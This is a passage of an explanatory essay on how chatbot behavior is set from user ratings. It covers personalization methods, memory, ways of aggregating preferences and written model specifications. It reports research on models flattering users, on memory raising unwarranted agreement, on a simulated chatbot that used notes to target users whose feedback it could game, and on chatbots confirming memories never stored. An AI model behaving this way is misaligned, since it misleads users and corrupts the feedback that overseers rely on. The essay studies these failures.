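The evidence leaves some room for this view. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. They also say that replacing a user's values with a chatbot's, however well meant, takes something away from that person. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues criticize research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it, and say that sycophancy is hard to tell apart from related behavior. Cheng and colleagues partly address the first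 criticism, since they asked participants in their experiments about quality and trust.

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline for this comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), objects that popular online comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

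Cheng and colleagues conceded in their response that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with paid online workers. A close friend might have sided with the user more often, or less, because friends have to live with the consequences. The models also sided with 51% of people whom members of the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole had judged to be in the wrong. The forum's own figure was 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so no model could be harsher than the forum on these posts.

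Taking ratings at face value makes most sense when the rater knows the relevant facts and lives with the result. Nobody can judge better than the user whether an answer was too long or too cold. It makes less sense when the user holds a false belief, because a person who thanks Claude for exposing a plot that doesn't exist approves of what they take to be the truth, not of being misled. Users who regret a message they sent have changed their own minds, so no outsider has to overrule them. Respecting the choices of the woman in Oregon doesn't settle what she owes her sister.

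## Per-user personalization: methods, tests and limits

Users who disagree about how warm or blunt a chatbot should be don't all need the same default. Personalization fits a model's behavior to one user. In the earlier example of 100 users, it is the only way to remove the 9 points of loss that come from sharing one setting. But a provider has to learn what each user wants, often from very little data, and some of what users want affects other people.

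### From a line of text to extra weights

| Method | What is personal | What stays shared | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and custom instructions | Choices or a short text | All the weights | A few choices or sentences from the user |
| Memory | Notes, summaries or past chats | All the weights | Earlier conversations or linked accounts |
| Reward model with a vector per user | A short list of numbers | The chatbot and most of the reward model | Several ratings linked to the user |
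| Weight adapter | A small set of extra weights | The original weights | Examples from the user or a similar group |

Custom instructions and personality settings take effect immediately and need no ratings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) mentions ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context" as current examples. ChatGPT also has settings for tone and warmth. But Gârbacea argues that a prompt can guide a model's surface behavior but does not easily change how it reasons.

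Memory saves users from having to describe themselves. The service stores earlier chats, a summary of them or facts extracted from them, and adds some of this to the next prompt. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini can also use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app also uses data from Facebook and Instagram. Reward models and adapters for individual users, by contrast, still seem to be mainly a subject of research.

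A personalized reward model can give the same answer a different score for each user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, calculate user *i*'s score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *w*ᵢ₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ᵢₖφₖ(*x*, *y*)

The functions φ₁ to φₖ each score the answer in a different way and are the same for everyone. Only the vector, the numbers *w*ᵢ₁ to *w*ᵢₖ, is specific to the user. Suppose one function measured brevity and another warmth, although functions learned in real training may have no such clear meaning. A short, cool answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, while a long, warm one scores 0.3 and 0.9. For a user with the vector (0.8, 0.2), the short answer gets 0.76 and the long one 0.42. For a user with (0.2, 0.8), the short answer gets 0.34 and the long one 0.78.

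The vector changes only the scores. To change what the user reads, the provider can have the shared chatbot write several answers and send the one with the highest personal score, or it can use the scores to train an adapter. Researchers have tried several related designs, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses some of them for comparison. One design, PAL, gives each user an ideal point in a space that all users share, much like the ideal settings in the averaging model.

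An adapter's extra weights can change the model's behavior more deeply. The usual type is called LoRA. A provider could train an adapter for one person or for a group, such as programmers who want terse answers. A group adapter needs less data from each member but ignores differences within the group. An adapter fits only one version of the shared weights, so the provider may have to retrain it after each pooled update.

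Cai and colleagues warn that training personal parameters from scratch on a few ratings leads to overfitting, where the model learns accidental features of its examples. If the three answers a user liked all happened to contain lists, the adapter might put lists in every answer.

### What learned personalization adds

*PRISM-X* (2026) tested four versions of a chatbot on real people: the original model, one personalized through its prompt, one fine-tuned on feedback from a diverse group, and one fine-tuned for the individual. Participants saw an answer from each version and picked their favorite. They chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

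Most of this advantage came from other people's feedback. After longer conversations, the individually tuned model was 1.7 times as likely as the original to be ranked first, and the group-tuned model was 1.6 times as likely. In the test with single answers, individual tuning raised the odds that people would choose a model by about 12% over group tuning, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests.

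*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) compared LoRA adapters with the simpler method of putting examples from the user in the prompt. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which people rated answers from various models. The table shows how much the wording of the model's answers overlapped with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

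| Examples from the user | Examples in the prompt | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 0.301 | 0.264 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so the adapter's small changes may be noise. The adapter improved with more examples on two other measures, but with eight examples it still did worse than the prompt on both.

These results seem to conflict, because fine-tuning beat prompting in *PRISM-X*. Fine-tuning probably did better there partly because it drew on many people's feedback, while an adapter for one person is trained on only a handful of that person's examples. The prompted version also wrote shorter answers, and participants marked it down for that.

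Advocates of personalization report larger gains. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. But unlike *PRISM-X*, that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of individual tailoring from that of extra training or information.

The evidence on reward models is also thin. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from two collections of real ratings, keeping only people who had given at least five preference pairs. After further filtering for controversial examples, 131 users remained from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and 723 from PRISM. Many other tests use simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one benchmark, PersonalLLM, in which each "user" is a combination of existing reward models. This favors methods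 that represent a user as a weighted combination of scoring functions, because the simulated users have that form, though real people may not.

### Why a personal model still needs other people's ratings

Suppose that users' ideal settings vary around the average with variance τ², and that each rating reveals the user's ideal with random noise of variance σ². If the provider relies only on the average of a user's own *n* ratings, its expected squared error is σ²/*n*. If it relies only on the average of all users, the error is τ². If it gives weight *w* to the user's own ratings and 1 − *w* to the general average, the error is

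*w*²σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²τ²

which is lowest at

*w* = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²)

The table shows the result for τ² = 0.1 and σ² = 1, where users differ but a single rating is a poor guide to what the user who gave it wants.

| User's own ratings | Best weight on them | Error from own ratings alone | Error from the general average alone | Error from the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
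| 5 | 33% | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 83% | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.017 |

When a user has given fewer than ten ratings, a chatbot that used only that user's feedback would do worse than one with no personalization. New users and people who seldom rate responses therefore still depend on other people's feedback.

The participation gap can persist despite personalization for the same reason. In the example of 100 users, only the ten who wanted lavish praise gave ratings, so the provider would take the general average to be 1. With the weights in the table, a user who wanted no praise and began to rate would get a setting of 0.67 after five ratings and 0.17 after 50. Users who never rate would stay at 1. The provider might also underestimate how much users differ, because it has to estimate τ² from the people who rate. Since all ten agree, it would have little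 reason to give weight to the new rater's own feedback.

Cai and colleagues use other people's data to find a good starting point for each user. For every user in the training data, their system starts with a shared vector, adjusts it using a few of the user's ratings, and checks how well the adjusted vector predicts the user's other ratings. It then uses the errors to improve both the shared vector and the scoring functions. Users whose preferences are hard to predict count for more, so that the starting point doesn't suit only the majority. Cai and colleagues report that this method consistently outperformed competing methods on preference datasets.

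A provider can also pool feedback only among similar users. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that its reward model became more accurate when it also used similar users' ways of scoring answers. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) warns that this kind of pooling can turn into profiling. A system that matches a user with people of the same age or from the same country may assign that user tastes they don't have.

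The formula also assumes that preferences stay the same. If someone moves from learning to program to doing it for a living, their old ratings may no longer reflect what they want. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as those about communication style, are fairly stable, and that a good system would adapt more quickly to changes in the others. But adapting more quickly means relying on fewer, more recent ratings, which gives the general average more weight again.

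### Whether separate models stay separate

Users may also change to resemble the model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) mathematically models writers who adopt some of a chatbot's style while the chatbot learns from their writing. Each writer moves towards a blend of their own preferred style and the chatbot's, with weight λ on the chatbot's.

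In the personalized version, every writer has a separate chatbot. In each update, a share ρ of the new text comes from that writer and the remaining 1 − ρ comes from everyone. If ρ is 0, all the chatbots end up with the same style. If ρ is even slightly above 0, they settle on distinct styles, as long as the writers' preferred styles differ and nobody copies the chatbot completely.

When all writers have the same λ, the final difference between any two of them is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) of the difference between their preferred styles. The difference between their chatbots is ρ times as large as the difference between the writers. With λ = 0.5, this gives:

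| Personal share ρ | Difference left between writers | Difference left between their chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A small personal share therefore keeps the chatbots from becoming identical but leaves them very similar. In simulations with 100 writers, Thejaswi and colleagues found that raising ρ from 0 to 1 tripled their measure of the writers' diversity, from 0.057 to 0.171.

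Thejaswi and colleagues also identify an externality when everyone uses the same fixed chatbot. A writer who adopts its style may gain clarity, but other writers then have one less distinctive style to contrast with their own. Suppose closeness to the chatbot's polished style has a weight of 3 in each writer's payoff, while standing out from others and keeping one's own style each have a weight of 1. A self-interested writer then moves two-thirds of the way to the chatbot's style, but the group would do best if everyone moved halfway.

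This work is theoretical, and Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit the model to data from real writers. The model concerns style, so it doesn't show that people's opinions would converge or stay apart in the same way. Some convergence is useful, for example when a shared convention makes scientific papers easier to read.

### Five days of personalized advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested personalization on 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with summaries of their earlier sessions, one with a profile based on a long survey, or one with no personal information.

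In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot over time and found it more competent and useful. Personalization made no significant difference to any of these changes, even though participants clearly noticed it. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more. But every group used a chatbot, so the changes could also have come from other things that happened over the five days, such as answering the same questions repeatedly.

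Personalization did affect people's willingness to follow the chatbot's advice. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing than the group without personalization. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, so its instructions to personalize may have made people less willing. Willingness then rose faster in the survey group than in the group without personalization.

The two personalized groups differed in other ways, even though memory and a survey profile both add text to the same kind of prompt. After the study, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalization, whose comfort with asking people had fallen. The memory group showed no such benefit. The rate at which its members revealed personal information also grew faster than it did among people without personalization, although Akbulut and colleagues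 did not plan this analysis in advance.

Five days may be too short for some effects to appear. The chatbot had also escalated emotional conversations in a pilot study, so the researchers changed its instructions for all groups to prevent this. A product without such instructions might affect people more strongly.

### Memory and flattery

A chatbot that knows a user's opinions can flatter that user more precisely. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to use notes about users to target those whose feedback it could game. Later studies have tested whether memory also makes ordinary commercial models more agreeable.

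Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students at American colleges. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from those conversations. A memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama became 25% more agreeable when it received the conversations themselves. It also became 15% more agreeable when it received artificial conversations that didn't come from the user, so personal information was not the only cause.

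*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured only agreement that the facts or circumstances didn't justify, since agreement can be the right response. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented people that invited such unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. With the person's own profile, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

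The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The combined increase was 2.4 points when the conversation was about science and mathematics, and 3.5 points when it was with the person in the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that these figures measure how sensitive the models were to invented profiles, not how often real users receive bad advice.

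How the service stores memories also affects sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models that received extracted memories were on average 2.4 times as sycophantic on science questions as models that received the original chat history, and about 1.6 times as sycophantic on moral questions. Extracted memories also caused more sycophancy than summaries of the chats, possibly because extraction removes context. For instance, a note that a user thinks sugar makes children hyperactive may omit that the user had asked whether this was true.

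Memory also makes a new kind of false agreement possible. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a chatbot will confirm a memory it never stored. A user might say, "As I told you last week, my doctor approved this", and the chatbot might agree even though that conversation never happened.

Critics also worry that personalization will isolate people with their own opinions. Jain and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked participants to rate how closely a model's explanations of political topics reflected their views. Ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale when the model could infer those views from earlier chats.

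Gârbacea replies that a shared model can also narrow opinion, citing a study in which extensive use of language models was followed by a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Gârbacea adds that many users don't want a filter bubble, and that a personalized system could learn and respect that preference. That preference would be hard to learn from ratings, though, because few people are likely to press thumbs-up on an answer that challenges their politics.

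Providers can reduce the risk by leaving out a user's profile when a question calls for a factual correction, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. Personal parameters would also limit some of the damage, because a user who rewarded flattery would change only their own chatbot. But that user would lose a safeguard, since other people's ratings would no longer help keep their chatbot frank.

### Privacy, cost and auditing

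Personalization requires a provider to keep information about each user. Gârbacea points out that even preferences that seem harmless can reveal a person's politics, health or sexual orientation. The usual answer is to collect no more than necessary and let users see, correct and delete their profiles. This works well when the profile is a written note, but most people couldn't tell whether a vector or an adapter contained something they wanted to remove.

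The storage and computation needed depend on the method. A vector of 100 numbers takes about 400 bytes, so vectors for ChatGPT's 900 million users would need 360 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If an adapter took 10 megabytes, adapters for the same users would need 9 petabytes, or 25,000 times as much. Gârbacea cites a system called S-LoRA that runs thousands of adapters on a single graphics processor, which makes serving them less of an obstacle. Memory requires extra computation because the model has to read the stored text each time. The students in Jain and colleagues' study produced an average of about 34,000 tokens, or word-pieces, of conversation in two weeks.

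Personalization makes auditing harder, because testing the default version no longer shows how the chatbot treats everyone. Ten settings with two options each produce 1,024 combinations, and written memories make the number practically unlimited. Gârbacea recommends independent audits and preference models that people can inspect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment suggests a method for part of such an audit. An auditor can ask the same question with no profile, with a matching profile and with another person's profile, then check whether the answer changes in ways it shouldn't. This can reveal common problems, but an auditor can try only a sample of profiles and may miss a combination of notes that leads to harm.

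### Preferences that affect other people

Even perfect personalization would leave out people who aren't part of the conversation. The woman in Oregon may prefer a chatbot that sides with her against her sister, but her profile doesn't record what her sister would want. Giving each user a separate model therefore removes conflicts between users over the default, but it doesn't protect other people affected by the advice.

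Kirk and colleagues propose that users should be able to personalize a chatbot only within bounds, which they divide into three tiers:

| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | The law, which the model's provider must apply | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
| Two | The model's provider or the company that builds an application on it | Present several views on a contentious topic |
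| Three | The user | A formal, brief or sarcastic tone |

A lower tier can't override a higher one. For example, a user may ask for a rude chatbot but can't get bomb-making instructions if the provider has forbidden them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that drawing these lines requires contentious value judgments. Their framework allocates those decisions but leaves most of them open.

Gârbacea offers a more specific rule. Users may choose style, tone, length and level of detail, because these mainly affect the users themselves. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms others should stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics and emotional situations fall in between and need safeguards.

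The family quarrel shows how hard this rule is to apply. Advice to skip an apology is legal and may contain nothing false, but it affects the sister. If the provider refused to personalize anything that affects other people, it could personalize very little advice about relationships or work.

One possible limit is to let personalization change how a chatbot speaks but not what it concludes. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply's approval of people's behavior changed their judgments about a conflict, but its tone made no significant difference. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalization made seven of nine models use more validating language about moral dilemmas but didn't systematically change how they assigned blame. But Jain and colleagues found that memory made three of their models less likely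 to tell users that they had done wrong. A provider that let users choose a gentler tone would therefore have to test whether that choice also made the chatbot less likely to tell them they were at fault.

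## Ways to set the behavior that stays shared

Even a fully personalized chatbot needs default behavior for new users. Few people would want each user to decide whether it explains how to build a bomb or says that a vaccine contains no tracking device. The table compares rules for setting this shared behavior. Its last column covers only what companies have said publicly.

| Rule | Who decides | Main cost | Known use by a provider |
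|---|---|---|---|
| Put the worst-off group first | The provider, by defining the groups | Lower average satisfaction | None |
| Hold a maximal lottery | The majority of raters | A minority can lose every time | None |
| Measure disagreement | The provider, after seeing it | More review and less certain scores | Research at OpenAI |
| Cap or reweight ratings | Raters, within the provider's limits | Linking ratings to people | Meta caps data per chatbot character |
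| Write a specification | The provider's staff, sometimes after consulting the public | Staff time and imperfect compliance | OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Putting the worst-off group first

Suppose again that 70% of users want answer A and 30% want B. A chatbot that gives A with probability *p* satisfies the majority with probability *p* and the minority with probability 1 − *p*. The lower of these two probabilities is highest when *p* is 0.5, so a max-min rule, which maximizes the welfare of the worst-off group, gives each answer half the time.

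| How the chatbot answers | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Average at 70/30 | Average at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 70% | 99% |
| A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows the problem with ignoring group size. If only 1% of users wanted B, the max-min rule would still produce B half the time. So somebody has to decide which groups count, and a group that wants help with fraud should not count.

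The rule requires much less of a trade-off when the groups' wishes are compatible. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, GPT-2, to write film reviews for two artificial groups. The larger group, 80% of the total, wanted positive reviews, and the other wanted short ones. Training on pooled preferences produced reviews that were positive but long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

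The method first sorts raters into groups. The developer starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. The developer then retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. When training the chatbot, the developer finds the group with the lowest reward, updates the chatbot to raise that reward, and checks again which group has the lowest reward.

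In a larger test, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different preferences. With equal numbers in each group, a single pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 67% to 72%. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) warns that such a bias could matter more in AI agents, because a reward model that guides a multi-step plan can disadvantage the minority at each step.

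Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the chatbots' answers over the original model's. The table averages the results for three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, ten to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, pooled training left the second group with a chatbot it liked less than the untrained one. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have used equal numbers of users for max-min training, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where the second group's gain is about 4 points. They tested only 50 prompts, so a gain that small could be chance.

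Max-min training is meant to protect small groups, but it works less well when it has little data from them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the minority's scores fell as its share of the raters shrank, and that the minority had to make up about 20% of the raters to get close to parity. The paper's remedy is to let the groups' reward models share part of what they learn.

Adjusting each group's weight during training may help the lowest-scoring group more than always training for that group. *APPA* (2026) compared the two approaches. Always training for the lowest-scoring group usually gave the groups similar scores, but both the lowest and the average score were worse than with adjustable weights. On one task, adjustable weights raised the lowest-scoring group's score from 0.66–0.72 to 0.81–0.84, depending on the model.

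Max-min training also requires scores that are comparable between groups. A reward model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so a developer could add 5 to all of one group's scores without changing any prediction. That group might then no longer count as the worst off.

The poorest users also aren't necessarily the worst off by this measure. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant slightly annoys the richer students, so the lowest group score is −1 if the chatbot mentions it and 0 if it doesn't. The max-min rule therefore leaves the grant out. The result would change only if the scores also reflected how much worse off the poorer students were to begin with.

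### Following majority comparisons

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a rule that protects majorities instead. In a maximal lottery, the chatbot picks its answer at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities can beat in a vote. This is like a game in which two players each name an answer, and the player whose answer has more support wins the difference in votes. The lottery π is a way to play that never loses on average:

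Σ π(*a*) *M*(*a*, *b*) ≥ 0 for every answer *b*

The sum runs over all answers *a*. π(*a*) is the probability of naming *a*, and *M*(*a*, *b*) is the number of people who prefer *a* to *b* minus the number who prefer *b* to *a*.

In the earlier example with five people and three colors, blue beats both red and green by one vote. A player who always names blue can't lose, so the lottery always chooses blue. In the 70/30 case it always chooses A, and it would do so even if the split were 51/49. It chooses at random only when no answer beats all the others, as in a tie. For example, suppose Ana ranks the colors red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so the lottery chooses each color a third of the time.

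Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 artificial comparisons for each case. In the five-person example, standard reward training made the model choose red almost every time, while training designed to imitate a maximal lottery made it choose blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the model trained with the standard method switched to blue, and the one trained with the lottery method still chose blue. With Ana, Bob and Carla, the standard method led to an arbitrary choice of green, while the lottery method led to each color about a third of the time.

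Near-duplicates also don't affect a maximal lottery, so a provider could not change the winner by adding a second shade of green. Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery, so it has these advantages and the guarantee about average welfare described earlier.

But the lottery doesn't account for how much people care. It would leave out the Pell Grant because 80% of users prefer not to see it. It also counts only the people who give comparisons, so ten raters who all want praise would outvote ninety silent users who don't want it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that the method needs data from a representative sample. Their experiments used a single prompt and three one-word answers, a much simpler setting than a chatbot used by millions.

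### Making disagreement visible

A provider can't weigh a disagreement that its reward model hides. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger when people disagree more. The predicted chance that someone prefers A to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

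where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the prediction is 92%. If both are 2, it falls to 64%, although the means are unchanged.

They tested these models in 2023 on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments described earlier. To measure hidden context, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from disagreement about the same answer. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined share showed the conflict between the two sets of judgments, even though the models were not told which instructions each rater had followed.

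The researchers also ranked answers cautiously, using a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range. In their other version, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, this cut the share of harmful answers that the model preferred from 32.1% to 13.4%. Without the cautious ranking, the new model did worse than the ordinary pooled model, which preferred 25.1%. With it, the new model was still 2 percentage points less accurate about helpfulness than the pooled model.

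This kind of caution protects people from answers that would harm them, but it doesn't keep them from missing answers that only they need. Mentioning the Pell Grant can score as low as −1 and omitting it scores 0, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out. A person who looked at the full range of scores might notice that some students need the information, although the comparisons may not show how badly they need it.

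Later work at OpenAI asked people for their reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank answers to contentious questions. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They published a full list, which preserves disagreements, and a core list with up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt.

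One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the chatbot to avoid religious commentary unless asked, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. Both requests are in the full list but not in the core list. A developer who trained only on the core list would not know that participants had disagreed.

In a follow-up test on 140 prompts, scores based on either list predicted individual participants' choices a little over 60% of the time and matched the group's overall ranking on about 75% of comparisons. Although the two lists did about equally well, the discarded criteria may still matter, because testing agreement with the whole group provides little information about people who disagree with it.

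Hitzig and colleagues present their data as a way to examine a model's behavior and warn that a higher score isn't always better. This approach takes more effort than collecting clicks, because people have to read several answers and explain what they want. The provider must still decide what to do about the disagreements it finds.

### Limiting and reweighting individual raters

A few users can dominate the data by rating answers more often than everyone else. If one person rates 200 answers and 50 others rate two each, the first person supplies two-thirds of the ratings. A provider that counts at most five ratings per person would reduce that share to just under 5%.

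To apply such a cap, the provider has to know which ratings came from the same account, at least until it has counted them. It could then remove the user IDs before training, so a cap needn't conflict with Anthropic's practice of detaching them. But caps don't stop someone from opening many accounts, and they don't correct the participation gap if most raters want the same thing.

Reweighting addresses that gap more directly. In the example of 100 users, suppose five of the 90 who want frank comments begin to rate, alongside the ten who want lavish praise. A simple average sets the level of praise at 0.67. If the provider knows that the five represent 90 people, it can give each of them a weight of 18, which brings the average to 0.1, the best shared setting.

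However, reweighting gives each of the five a great deal of influence. If one of them clicks the wrong button and so appears to want lavish praise, the default rises from 0.1 to 0.28. By a standard formula for weighted surveys, these 15 ratings are only about as informative as six equally weighted ones. Reweighting increases some individuals' influence while a cap limits it, so a provider that used both would have to balance them.

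In practice the provider wouldn't know how many silent users want frankness. It might know their country, language or subscription plan, and could weight the ratings so that raters match all users on those traits. This works only if raters have similar preferences to the silent users who share those traits. If people who enjoy praise are more likely than others to rate, whatever their country, weighting by country won't help. And if nobody who wants frankness rates, the provider has no ratings from them to give more weight to.

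The experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues supports the idea that the mix of raters matters, but they didn't test how well reweighting would repair the damage. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adjusts the training signal without changing the sample. Its method compares each answer's reward with the usual rewards for the same preference group. For example, if one group's scores typically vary by 4 points and another's by 1, a 1-point improvement counts for more in the second group.

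A provider should also test whether users can get around its limits. An and Du describe how designers of automated auctions measure "regret", the most a participant could gain by misreporting. In the earlier example, the user who exaggerated to influence an average had a regret of 0.02, which a median would have reduced to zero. Designers usually have a program search for the most profitable lie, but a weak search can miss it and make a rule look safer than it is.

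Meta limits each chatbot character to 3% of the training conversations. This is the closest known example of a cap in a commercial product, but it doesn't limit individual users.

### Written rules that outrank ratings

All of these methods take people's preferences as the starting point. For safety limits and factual standards, providers instead write down what the model should do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks its rules:

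- Neither users nor developers can override hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb.
- Users can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction.
- The model can adjust its tone and style to the context without an instruction.

User feedback could reasonably set the defaults for tone and style, while the hard rules would stay the same no matter how many users gave feedback against them. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people outside the company can comment but not vote. A group drawn from several departments approves the final text.

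Anthropic's similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, points out that Anthropic's instructions take precedence over those of the businesses that build on Claude, and that those businesses' instructions take precedence over users' requests.

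Anthropic uses the constitution in training. Fortune (2026) reports that the model critiques and revises its own answers according to these principles, so the company doesn't rely only on human feedback. In the method as Anthropic described it in 2023, a grader model also picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle. A principle can therefore influence the model's answers to questions where no user has rated an answer.

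Compliance with the Model Spec is only one of the reward signals that OpenAI combines during training, so user approval can override a written rule if the developer gives it enough weight, as in the short story example. To make a rule binding, the developer would have to reject every answer that breaks it, however well the answer scores otherwise. OpenAI's promise to block a launch over bad behavior is closer to this, although it applies to whole models and not single answers.

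The GPT-4o update made the model flatter people even though the Model Spec already had a rule against it. OpenAI admits that its models still don't fully follow the document. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the model to break an old one, and it can't cover every situation. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers hadn't yet studied how well models trained on a constitution follow each of its principles. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible. It reported that newer models complied better, though part of the improvement came from judging older models by newer rules.

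### Asking the public what the rules should be

Both companies have asked members of the public to help write these rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The voting software identified two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept only statements with enough support in both groups.

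*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule, but a simple majority was not enough. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller would have 72.5% support overall and still fail. Each group therefore has a veto, but only if it is large and distinct enough for the software to detect. The method also leaves the hardest conflicts unresolved. The researchers dropped both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

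Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The two did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, especially on disability. Both reflected liberal opinions more closely than conservative ones. Changing who wrote the rules therefore had a small but measurable effect.

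The public controlled only part of the process. The organizers chose participants who already knew something about generative AI, removed statements they considered unsuitable and merged similar ones. Four researchers, two from each organization, turned the statements into principles, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). The researchers also reused training prompts chosen for Anthropic's constitution. They later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. An early version of the models answered "hey" with an apology for its harmful replies, because the training data was weighted too heavily toward harmlessness.

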